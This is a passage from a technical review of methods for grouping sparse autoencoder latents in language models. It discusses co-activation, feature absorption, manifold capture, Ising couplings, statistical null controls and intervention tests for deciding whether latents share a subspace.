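The weights w let each past latent add back its own decoder direction (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). The matrix M lets it also add the directions of eight other latents, with one learned weight for each link. They compared four ways of choosing the eight:

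- random latents
- the latent's partners
- random latents whose decoder directions overlap with its own as much as those of its partners do
- the latents with the nearest decoder directions

They fitted the corrections on 1,024 documents and tested them on 256 others. Linking each latent to those with the nearest decoder directions improved reconstruction more than linking it to its co-activation partners. The partners did only slightly better than random latents with the same overlap, so co-activation added little to what the decoder directions already provided.

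Luo and colleagues had expected the partners to do better. They conclude that useful past information lies mainly along each latent's own direction, but note that reconstruction may be a weak test of whether interactions matter. The possible gains were probably small, since a latent's own past firing removed at most 0.89% of the SAE's error.

The result makes sense if partners are topic vocabulary. In a text about sport, other sports words are more likely to appear nearby, but the topic doesn't determine which one appears at a given token. Adding the directions of all eight would therefore be wrong at most tokens.

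### What fires on the same token

In a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, counting two latents as co-activating only when they fired at the same token. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both latents fire divided by the number where at least one does. They then removed weak links between latents until no connected group contained more than 200.

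In Gemma, so many latents fired together on the token that marks the start of each text that the method needed an extremely high threshold to break up the groups. Clarke and colleagues solved this by ignoring special tokens. This is an observed example of the distortion expected at the first token.

Most latents were not grouped with any others. The rest formed clusters, which became fewer and smaller in wider SAEs. One cluster in GPT-2 Small contained eight latents, one for each day of the week plus a "hub". A PCA plot of the cluster's activity showed the days in a ring in calendar order, as Engels and colleagues had found.

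These seven latents never fire together, so without the hub linking them, the search would probably have left them isolated. When a day's name has no space before it, the hub fires alongside that day's latent. Even a hub that fired on every day-name token would have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/7 with each day's latent, if the days were equally common. The hub is also easy to misread, because on its own it looks like a second latent for Tuesday.

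Other clusters had different causes:

- *A scale of quantity.* In Gemma, a latent for "some of" and another for "all of" fire together on "most of". As the balance shifts from the first to the second, the phrases shift from "many of" to "almost all of". This is the best example in the study of latents that jointly represent one quantity.
- *Position.* Five latents in GPT-2 respond mostly to characters in web addresses, and several of them fire at different distances from the start of the final part of the address.
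- *Ambiguity.* Latents for different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "how difficult this is", fire together when the context leaves the meaning open. Two meanings can compete in this way without sharing a subspace.

Clarke and colleagues found these by searching for clusters that they could interpret, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

Joint firing also doesn't show whether the latents combine into a new concept. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which an SAE can represent with a single latent for the company or with latents for "star" and "coffee" that fire together. In the second case, the SAE's linear decoder cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both a star and coffee. *PolySAE* adds interaction terms between latents to address this.

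### How absorption removes a latent from its group

The latents themselves may also be distorted before they are grouped. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in Gemma with latents for the number words from "two" to "ten", but not "one". They trained a linear probe to distinguish number words from other tokens. The latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the probe fires most strongly on "one", yet it rarely fired with the latents in the cluster. They suggest that the cause may be *absorption*, in which a specific latent represents part of what a more general one would otherwise represent.

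Absorption happens because of hierarchical co-occurrence, where a specific feature never appears without a general one. Every "one" is a number word, for instance. Suppose the model represents "number word" along a direction g and "one" along a direction u at right angles to it, each with strength 1. The activation for "one" then contains g + u. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

- It can fire a general latent for g and a specific latent for u.
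- It can fire only the specific latent, with its decoder direction changed to (g + u)/√2, and keep the general latent off.

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one latent instead of two and lowers the summed size of the latents from 2 to 1.41. Any of the usual sparsity limits therefore favours absorption. The encoder can keep the general latent off for "one" by reading along g − u, which gives 0 on that word and 1 on other number words.

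The next table shows how this changes the measures used for grouping. It assumes that number words make up 1% of tokens and that every specific feature has its own direction at right angles to the others:

| Pair of latents | Measure | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and specific | Same-token co-activation ratio | 100 | 0 |
| General and specific | Cosine between decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
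| Two specific latents that both absorbed the general feature | Same-token co-activation ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Two specific latents that both absorbed the general feature | Cosine between decoder directions | 0 | 0.50 |

Absorption turns strong co-activation between a general latent and a specific one into complete exclusion, so a method that groups latents by joint firing misses the link between them. A method that groups latents by the similarity of their decoder directions makes the opposite mistake. If each of the seven dog-breed latents absorbed a general "dog" direction, every pair would have a cosine of 0.50 instead of 0, and a similarity threshold might group them even though they share only that direction.

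Absorption could also explain why clusters are smaller in wide SAEs. Clarke and colleagues suggest that finer-grained latents fire more independently. But a wider SAE has more specific latents that could absorb general ones, which would lower co-activation too. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Absorption is also a problem for feature families, which depend on a parent firing alongside its children.

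### Capture, shattering and dilution

The study by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) was an attempt to find latents that represent one structure while leaving out those that merely occur together. They call a curved, low-dimensional structure in the activations, such as the weekday circle, a *manifold*. An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- *Capture.* A small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the whole group fires at every point on it.
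- *Shattering.* Each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, so the latents exclude one another.
- *Dilution.* Several latents fire at each point, with overlapping ranges, and the total is much larger than the number of dimensions in the subspace.

To see which happens in practice, they trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and reconstructed each known manifold from a growing number of latents. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

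Calendar years are an example. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A token for 1987 might therefore activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. With ten digit latents and ten decade latents, 100 pairs could fire together and 90 pairs (two digits or two decades) could not. Searching only for latents that fire together, or only for latents that never do, would not describe the whole group.

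Groups of latents seem more stable than their members. Across different SAEs, the latents' decoder directions matched poorly, but their activity on the points of a single manifold matched well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that the set of latents active for a text is a meaningful unit. But when researchers changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the changes in the set did not match the changes in meaning, which is a reason for caution about sets of latents in general.

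### Direct couplings from an Ising model

To separate direct links from those produced by a shared cause, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let s_i be +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent given the state of all the others.

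The French latents show what this can achieve. For two latents on their own, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln [P(both fire) × P(neither fires) / (P(only i fires) × P(only j fires))]

The two latents that each fire on half of French tokens fire together on 2.5% of all tokens, each fires alone on another 2.5%, and neither fires on the remaining 92.5%. This gives a strong coupling of J = ¼ ln 37, or about 0.90. Adding a third latent that fires on every French token drops the coupling between the first two to zero, because once we know that a token is French, whether one of them fires doesn't help predict whether the other does.

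The model can therefore remove the effect of a shared topic or language only if other latents track that topic or language. If none tracks it clearly, part of the false coupling remains.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues group latents by the size of their couplings and ignore the sign, so the method can find both latents that fire together and latents that exclude each other. They then keep the groups whose activity has only a few main dimensions. The average sign of the couplings within a group indicates how the SAE represents the manifold. It is near +1 for capture, near −1 for shattering and near 0 for dilution. For the 20 latents for years, which have 100 positive and 90 negative couplings, the average would be about 0.05.

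Exclusion is much harder to detect than joint firing when latents are rare. Suppose weekday names make up 1% of tokens, so each day's latent fires on 0.14%. If the Monday and Tuesday latents were independent, they would fire together about twice in a million tokens, and there would be a 13% chance that they never did. Seeing no joint firing in that sample would therefore be weak evidence that they exclude each other.

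The SAE that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues searched for new manifolds has 32,768 latents, which form 537 million pairs. Allowing for that many tests, one would need about 11 million tokens to establish that the Monday and Tuesday latents exclude each other, or 1.1 billion if weekday names were ten times rarer. A general weekday latent in the model would help, because exclusion is easy to see once we know that a token names a day.

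Absorption also produces negative coupling that looks the same as shattering, because a general latent and a specific latent that has absorbed it never fire together.

### How hard were the tests?

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The couplings matched the manifolds most clearly when the SAE allowed a moderate number of latents to fire. They were weaker when it allowed fewer, and the groups fragmented when it allowed many. The researchers also found that real SAEs dilute manifolds, which is the condition where the groups are hardest to recover.

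They then compared five measures of similarity on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and took the top three latents for each. A successful measure should give high similarity within each set of three and low similarity between sets. The results were:

| Measure | Separation of the three manifolds |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Among the two clearest |
| Conditional co-activation (the chance that one latent fires, given that the other does) | Among the two clearest |
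| Pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of the same-token co-activation ratio) | Not among the two clearest |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Failed |
| Pearson correlation of activation strengths | Failed |

This is a tiny test, with nine latents and 36 pairs, only nine of them within a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues judged the measures by how clearly the blocks stood out in a plot and did not report a score for each measure.

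The test was also easy in the most important respect, because colours, days and temperature have little to do with one another. The nine latents therefore included no pair that often occurs together but represents separate things. Conditional co-activation, a raw measure, would wrongly group such pairs. For the French latents, it is 0.5, compared with an overall firing rate of 0.05. Since conditional co-activation also succeeded, the test cannot show that Ising couplings are better at excluding mere co-occurrence. A harder test would add latents for words that often appear alongside temperatures, such as "forecast" and "rain".

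The synthetic benchmark has the same gap. Each data point combined randomly chosen manifolds, so no two tended to occur together.

Pearson correlation may have failed because it depends on how strongly latents fire, as well as on when they fire. Suppose two latents fire exactly when a temperature is mentioned, but one grows stronger as the temperature rises and the other grows weaker. Their on/off signals have a correlation of 1. If these mentions are rare and the temperatures are spread evenly over the range, their strengths have a correlation of only about 0.5, because the opposite trends partly cancel.

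Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also ran the whole procedure without labels on one SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty or imprecision in scientific contexts. Their steering experiments supported the temperature and colour manifolds but did not test the new group. Scientific writing is a type of document, so this group needs more checking than the others. The researchers call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the couplings.

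### Why the results on decoder directions don't conflict

Decoder similarity failed to find the members of a manifold in the test by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, but linking latents by decoder similarity worked better than linking them by co-activation in the test by Luo and colleagues. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things.

On the weekday circle, the directions for Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite, although they belong to the same feature. Luo and colleagues were trying to reconstruct the activation a few tokens after a latent had fired. If the model still carries some trace of Monday at that point, a latent that points almost the same way as Monday's can help rebuild it, while Thursday's would push the reconstruction in the opposite direction. Decoder similarity is therefore a good way to refine a reconstruction, even though it is a poor test of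 whether latents belong to the same feature.

The studies also used different windows: Bhalla, Fel and colleagues analysed which latents fire together on the same input, while Luo and colleagues counted firings up to 16 tokens apart. In the earlier schedule example, a window of 16 tokens linked Monday to room numbers as strongly as to Tuesday.

The choice of latents matters too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared the measures on latents they already knew to represent a manifold, while Luo and colleagues found partners for latents throughout the dictionary, most of which probably belong to no manifold. The reconstruction result is therefore no reason for someone looking for the weekday circle to return to grouping by decoder direction. There is also no reason to expect Ising groups to help predict later activations, since nobody has tested them for that.

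## Which controls separate shared geometry from the confounds?

No single control removes every confound. Subtracting document means deals with language but not with shared paragraphs, and a statistical test can show that two latents are related without showing that they share a subspace. A researcher therefore needs several controls, applied in this order:

| Step | Confound it removes | What it leaves | Real signal it may destroy |
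|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drop sink and spike tokens | Correlation from a few huge activations | Heads that attend to sinks and so weaken many signals at once | Context that the model stores at punctuation |
| 2. Subtract position means | The average effect of each text position | Position within a paragraph, copying between neighbouring tokens | Features that really track position |
| 3. Subtract document means | Language, overall topic, fixed formatting | Anything that changes within a document | Features that stay constant through a document |
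| 4. Measure co-variation within documents | Differences between documents in firing rate or strength | Shared paragraphs, lists and code blocks | Links between values that rarely appear in the same document |
| 5. Compare with nulls | Chance correlation between slow signals | Real common causes | Weak links between rare latents |
| 6. Test the geometry on held-out text | Bundles of separate features | Shapes that reflect word statistics | Two-dimensional features with independent coordinates, such as a city's latitude and longitude |
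| 7. Intervene on the model | Shapes that the model does not use | Side effects on overlapping features | Features that matter only for behaviour nobody tested |

### Removing tokens and means

Researchers have to remove spike tokens before computing means, because the spikes distort them. Suppose ordinary values in a coordinate have a standard deviation of 1, and one newline in a 1,000-token document has the value 1,000. The newline raises the document mean by about 1. If the researcher subtracts this mean and then drops the newline, every remaining token shifts down by about one standard deviation. Documents without a spike do not shift, so the subtraction creates a new document-level signal.

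A simple rule is to drop the first position and any token whose activation norm is more than, say, ten times the median. Luo and colleagues removed only the start-of-text position from their SAE training data, which would leave in any spikes at newlines.

The second and third steps use Song and Zhong's split of an activation into overall, position, document and remaining parts. For a signal x at position t of document c, the remainder is

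x(c,t) − (mean at position t) − (mean of document c) + (overall mean)

The researcher adds the overall mean back because subtracting the other two means removes it twice. This formula is exact when all texts have the same length and no tokens are missing. If dropped tokens leave gaps, the researcher can subtract the two sets of means in turn until neither changes.

Document means seem to carry the information that this step should remove. Song and Zhong compared the means of text passages in GPT-2 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within clusters, which roughly correspond to documents or topics, and 0.10 between clusters. The difference was smaller for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, with 0.60 within clusters and 0.47 between them.

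Subtracting the document mean also removes part of any feature that changes slowly across tokens. For a signal with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring tokens, the mean accounts for about 4% of the variance in 1,000-token documents and 26% in 128-token ones. At a correlation of 0.99, it accounts for 18% even in 1,000-token documents. A feature that is constant throughout a document is removed entirely. For example, if a model represented "Monday" identically at every token of a diary entry, subtracting the mean would erase the weekday.

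### Squaring before subtracting

Subtracting document means can inflate energy correlation, as it does for the two French latents that each fire on half of French tokens. After subtraction, each latent is +0.5 or −0.5 in French text and 0 elsewhere. Their plain correlation falls from 0.47 to zero, as it should, but their squares are 0.25 at every French token and 0 elsewhere, so their energy correlation is exactly 1.

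The researcher should therefore square the signals first, then subtract the position means of the squares. This reduces the French pair's correlation to zero. It also removes the shared decline in variance that produced an energy correlation of 0.32 between unrelated directions.

For on/off firing, the equivalent control is to calculate the expected number of joint firings within each document and add up the results. This lowers the French pair's co-activation ratio from 10 to 1, and the ratio for "selection" and "design" within a 10-token window from 14 to about 1. Ising couplings can have a similar effect if other latents track the language or topic.

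The number of documents determines how certain the result is. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) matches latents between separately trained SAEs. It averages each latent's squared activation, and each product of two latents, within a document. It then treats the documents as independent observations and resamples whole documents to get confidence intervals.

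### Two nulls that swap or shift sequences

A null control repeats the analysis on data from which the effect of interest has been removed. The simplest version pairs a latent with another document's sequence:

1. Cut all documents to the same length and calculate the chosen statistic for latents i and j.
2. Pair latent i's sequence from each document with latent j's sequence from a randomly chosen other document, keeping the positions aligned.
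3. Recalculate the statistic over the whole corpus.
4. Repeat R times and report p = (1 + the number of repeats with a statistic at least as large) / (R + 1).

Luo and colleagues' reconstruction check with latents from unrelated text used the same idea.

Circular shifts keep both sequences in their own document but break their alignment:

1. For each document of L tokens, draw a shift s between g and L − g, where g is a guard distance.
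2. Move latent j's sequence s tokens later, putting the tokens that fall off the end at the beginning.
3. Recalculate the statistic over the whole corpus, repeat, and calculate p as before.

These two nulls treat the confounds in opposite ways. The next table gives the average co-activation ratio under each null for four pairs of latents. In every pair, both latents fire only within the stretch of text described, and they fire independently of each other there.

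| Where both latents fire | Actual ratio | Partner from another document | Circular shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| French documents (10% of the corpus) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The first 5% of every text | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| The first 5% of French texts | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| One paragraph, taking up 10% of each document | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping documents makes the French pair stand out from the null because the swapped partner is usually in another language. Circular shifts keep the language, so the French pair correctly does not stand out. However, they also move the second pair away from the start of the text, which makes that pair stand out instead. Requiring a pair to exceed both nulls is therefore safer.

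Even then, the pair at the start of French texts passes. A researcher could catch it by choosing each partner document from the same language, which would raise the null ratio to 200, but this requires knowing in advance that language matters.

### The limits of circular shifts

*fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) uses Fourier transforms to evaluate every possible shift of a sequence of L tokens in time proportional to L log L, so the method takes little compute. The smallest possible p-value for one sequence is 1/L, or about 0.002 for 512 tokens. This is far too large for testing 5.1 million pairs, where the usual correction requires p to be below about 0.00000001. Shifting many documents at once gives more power, and researchers can then measure how many standard deviations the real value lies above the mean of the shifted ones.

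The test is valid only if rotating the data leaves its statistical properties unchanged, which is doubtful for a text that begins with a title. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) regresses control variables out of both series before rotating one, and uses a guard distance of 30 steps. In one application this gave p = 0.0175, about three times the value from rotating the raw series. For latents, the controls could be the position means.

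Harris's *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) measures the association between two series over a segment, then repeats the measurement with one series shifted by up to N steps in either direction. Only the shifted series has to be stationary. The test rejects independence at level α only if the unshifted value is among the top α(N + 1). With N = 100 and α = 5%, it must be among the top 5 of 201 values. This conservative threshold halves the test's power compared with an approximate version that is valid for large N.

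Slow signals are the hardest case for shift controls. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) studies how brain activity follows natural stimuli and finds that small shifts barely change a strongly autocorrelated signal. As a result, the null distribution has a nonzero mean and a second peak at high correlations. Recordings shorter than a few minutes have too few usable shifts.

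Text has the same problem when a latent changes slowly from token to token. If a latent's correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.95, a shift of 59 tokens lowers its correlation with the original to 0.05, which leaves plenty of usable shifts in a 512-token document. If the neighbouring-token correlation is 0.99, even the largest possible shift, 256 tokens, leaves a correlation with the original of about 0.08.

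### Phase-randomised surrogates

A phase-randomised surrogate is an artificial signal that changes as slowly as the real one but is otherwise random. In each document, the researcher would:

1. Subtract the mean of signal j and take its Fourier transform, which gives a strength and a phase for each frequency.
2. Keep every strength but replace each phase with a random angle, using opposite angles for matching positive and negative frequencies so that the result is a real number.
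3. Transform back, add the mean, and recalculate the statistic.

Unlike circular shifts, this method produces as many surrogates as needed, even from a short text. The surrogates keep each document's mean, so the French pair would again look unremarkable.

Phase randomisation suits projections onto a direction better than SAE latents. It turns a latent that is zero at 99% of tokens into a signal that varies at every token and is often negative, so co-activation no longer has any meaning. It also spreads out bursts, so two bursty signals could look related only because they are burstier than the null. Replacing the largest surrogate value with the largest real value, and so on down the ranking, restores the original values but slightly changes the signal's frequency content.

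### The same analysis on an untrained transformer

Nulls that rearrange sequences cannot show whether a group depends on anything the model learned. For this, researchers can run the whole pipeline on a transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for individual latents, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained model with these variants:

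- All weights, including the token embeddings, replaced with random values that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.
- The same replacement, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- The model's actual weights before training began.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input embedding, as a control that should score at chance.

They trained an SAE on each variant and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then used it to judge which marked tokens the latent fired on. In many settings, the scores for random models were similar to those for the trained model, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between random and trained models was larger for the smallest models.

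But in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer. A random network can apparently pass on enough of the input's structure to produce latents that are easy to explain.

To apply this null to grouping, a researcher would:

1. Randomise the weights, once with the embeddings and once without.
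2. Run the same texts, drop the same tokens, and train an SAE of the same width and sparsity.
3. Group its latents with the same measure and threshold.
4. Compare the number, size and shape of the groups with those from the trained model.

An untrained model still has the clustering of topical words and the averaging that the causal mask produces. If groups of "selection" and "design" latents appear in both the trained and untrained models, they don't require a learned representation. But latents that respond to surrounding French text probably do require training, so a French group would pass this control even if its latents didn't share a subspace.

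A control that randomizes a model's layers but keeps its trained embeddings might still preserve learned structure. For example, months form a circle in simple word embeddings, and a similar circle in the model's own embeddings might pass through the random layers. Finding it there would suggest that the circle comes from the embeddings, not that it is an artefact.

### A pair that survives

The French latents fail at step 3, but the weekday circle passes. The within-document energy correlation between the circle's two coordinates is still 0.33 if weekday names make up 1% of the tokens in every document, and 0.29 if they make up 10% of the tokens in a tenth of the documents and are absent from the rest.

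The fourth row of the table of nulls is harder to deal with. Suppose every document has one paragraph about the weather that takes up 10% of its tokens. One latent represents temperature and another represents rainfall, and each fires on half the tokens of that paragraph, independently of the other. This is the French example again, with paragraphs in place of documents:

| Measure | French pair | Weekday circle | Weather pair |
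|---|---|---|---|
| Energy correlation over the corpus | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Energy correlation within documents | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Beats both sequence nulls after removing document means? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest share of active points on one line | 67% | 29% | 67% |

The weather pair scores higher than the circle on co-variation and passes every null that rearranges sequences. This result is statistically correct because temperature and rainfall do occur together, but the nulls were not designed to test whether their features share a subspace.

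Subtracting paragraph means would take the weather pair to zero and leave the circle near 0.33, as long as weekday names make up about 1% of the tokens in each paragraph. But it would also remove the signal for a weekday that the model represents throughout a paragraph, and concepts that share a sentence would still vary together. Only the last row of the table, which measures shape, separates the circle from both pairs.

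### Choosing contrastive negatives from the same document

Researchers could change the training objective instead of correcting for documents after training. In the contrastive loss of Bhalla and colleagues, the wrong candidates, called *negatives*, mostly come from other documents, so identifying the document is enough to reject most of them.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 pairs come from a single 1,000-token document. A code that only identifies the document gives every candidate the same similarity, so its loss is ln 1,000 = 6.91, the same as for a constant code. A code that changes with every 20-token sentence has a loss of 5.99, and the best code of this kind changes about every 24 tokens, so the loss now favours concepts that last for a sentence or two.

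The obvious shortcut is for a code to track position. A code that changed every 24 tokens according to the token's place in the document would score just as well without representing meaning. Subtracting each position's mean before training would remove the simplest form of this shortcut.

No published SAE for text appears to use only same-document negatives. In their main-text ablations, Bhalla and colleagues vary the distance to the matching token and the size of the high-level group, but not the source of the negatives. The closest SAE work is probably *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses negatives from both the same video clip and other clips.

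Speech research has tested the idea directly. Here the speaker's voice is the signal that stays constant, and the speech sounds, or phones, are what researchers usually want. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) trained a network to distinguish upcoming audio from negatives, then measured how well a classifier could identify phones from the result:

| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
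|---|---|
| Mixed speakers, including the current recording | 64.6% |
| Mixed speakers, excluding the current recording | 57.3% |
| Same speaker, including the current recording | 65.5% |
| Same speaker, excluding the current recording | 64.6% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |

Accuracy was 7–8 points lower in the setup most like that of temporal SAEs, where every negative came from other recordings and often from other speakers, than in the other setups. *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) explains that speaker information does not help to distinguish the right answer from negatives in the same recording, so training with those negatives does less to make the network learn it.

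Same-recording negatives also helped a system that finds the boundaries between speech sounds. In *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021), the phone-boundary score on one dataset was 80.2 with same-recording negatives and 72.0 with mixed ones. On another dataset the scores were 86.7 and 86.3, so the benefit varies a lot between datasets.

Changing the negatives may not completely remove the constant signal. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) reports that predictive coding models still represent the speaker, including two contrastive models trained with same-speaker negatives. Same-document negatives would therefore probably reduce a temporal SAE's preference for topic and language, but would not guarantee that its latents are free of them.

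### Rewarding middle timescales

Another option is to stop rewarding the slowest signals. Let ρ(k) be the correlation between a signal's values k tokens apart in the same document, using the mean and variance of the whole corpus. A simple score is

ρ(1) − ρ(200)

This score is high for signals that last from one token to the next but fade within 200 tokens. Independent noise scores 0 because its correlation is 0 at both distances, and a document-level signal scores 0 because its correlation is 1 at both. The persistent concept, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, scores 0.95. A concept that drifts much more slowly, with a correlation of 0.999 between neighbours, scores only 0.18.

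Position is again the main confound. A wave that repeats every 400 tokens takes the opposite value 200 tokens later, so it scores nearly 2, the maximum. The mean at each position would have to be removed before training.

None of the temporal SAE methods described so far rewards middle timescales in this way. Persistent SAEs come closest, but their objective favours whatever helps reconstruction. When Luo and colleagues gave the whole dictionary a single shared coefficient, it settled near 0.04, which is almost no memory. This suggests that reconstruction alone does little to encourage features that last a few sentences.

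### Irreducibility on held-out text

The remaining tests do not depend on which latents vary together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can be completely unrelated. An SAE can reconstruct its input exactly with two latents that have the same direction and never fire together, or with two latents at right angles that always fire together. The shape of the activations therefore needs a separate test.

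Scoring thousands of groups with the separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues and keeping the best will select some that look irreducible by chance. It is better to choose the group on one set of documents and calculate the indices on another. The split has to be by document because neighbouring tokens share much of their content.

Several other choices affect the result:

- *Use projections, not latent values.* Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared several ways of plotting the top three latents for days and for colours. Projecting the activations onto the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions recovered the shape most faithfully.
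- *Use the original activations.* Mean subtraction helps to find candidates, but it would move the "Monday" of the diary entry to the centre of the circle.
- *Choose tokens by meaning where possible.* Selecting every token that names a weekday avoids the false dependence that arises from keeping only tokens where a latent fires.
- *Compare with shuffled coordinates.* Mutual information tends to come out too high in small samples. With 20 bins on each axis and 1,000 tokens, two independent coordinates would appear to share roughly a quarter of a bit. Shuffling one coordinate among the tokens shows how much to expect by chance.

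The two indices detect different failures. The weather pair fails the mixture test because 67% of its active points lie on one line. Two independent normal signals with a shared switch would pass that test, because only about 8% of their points would be close to any single line, but they would fail the separability test.

### Moving activations within the subspace

Interventions show whether the model uses the proposed subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues averaged the activations in Llama 3.1 8B for each value of a concept, such as all tokens for Wednesday, and moved activations gradually from one average to another. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday. They also changed smoothly when the model had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe a temperature in words.

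Smooth change in the output is weak evidence of shared geometry, because moving an activation in small steps between almost any two points usually changes the output probabilities gradually, even if the points represent unrelated things. A stronger test is whether intermediate values appear in the output. If the days lie on a circle, the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is in the direction of Tuesday, so the model's answers should go from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. If each day had its own separate direction, the halfway point would be a mixture of Monday and Wednesday, and there would be no reason for Tuesday to appear. The test needs a value between the two endpoints, so it can be used for temperatures and colours but not for adjacent days such as Wednesday and Thursday.

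A straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre of the circle. At its midpoint, its distance from the centre is 22% of the radius, and the model has little information about the day. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday at full strength. If the model answers clearly all along the curved path but is uncertain in the middle of the straight one, it is probably using the circle.

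Removing latents is a poor substitute for moving activations because it only switches latents off at tokens where they naturally fire, which brings back the co-activation problem. Suvorikova and colleagues measure causal similarity by removing each latent's contribution and comparing the changes in the model's output. To first order, this similarity can't exceed how strongly the latents co-activate, weighted by their effect on the output if that effect depends on the input. Monday and Tuesday latents that never fire on the same token would score zero, although they share a plane. The French pair could score up to 0.5 on the same scale if the latents had equal and constant effects per unit of activation.

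Any intervention also needs a comparison with changes of the same size elsewhere in activation space. Luo and colleagues applied changes of 10% of the activation's length in opposite directions, then took half the difference between the two effects, which cancels any disturbance common to both. For a proposed plane, the researcher should also try random planes and the directions of other latents that fire in the same documents.

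For the weather pair, the researcher can move the activation along the temperature direction alone and then along the rainfall direction alone. If the first changes only what the model writes about temperature and the second only what it writes about rain, the two are separate features that happen to appear in the same paragraph. On the weekday circle, by contrast, changing either coordinate alone should change which day the model gives. An intervention that changes nothing does not prove that the subspace is meaningless, because the layer or the task may be wrong for the test.
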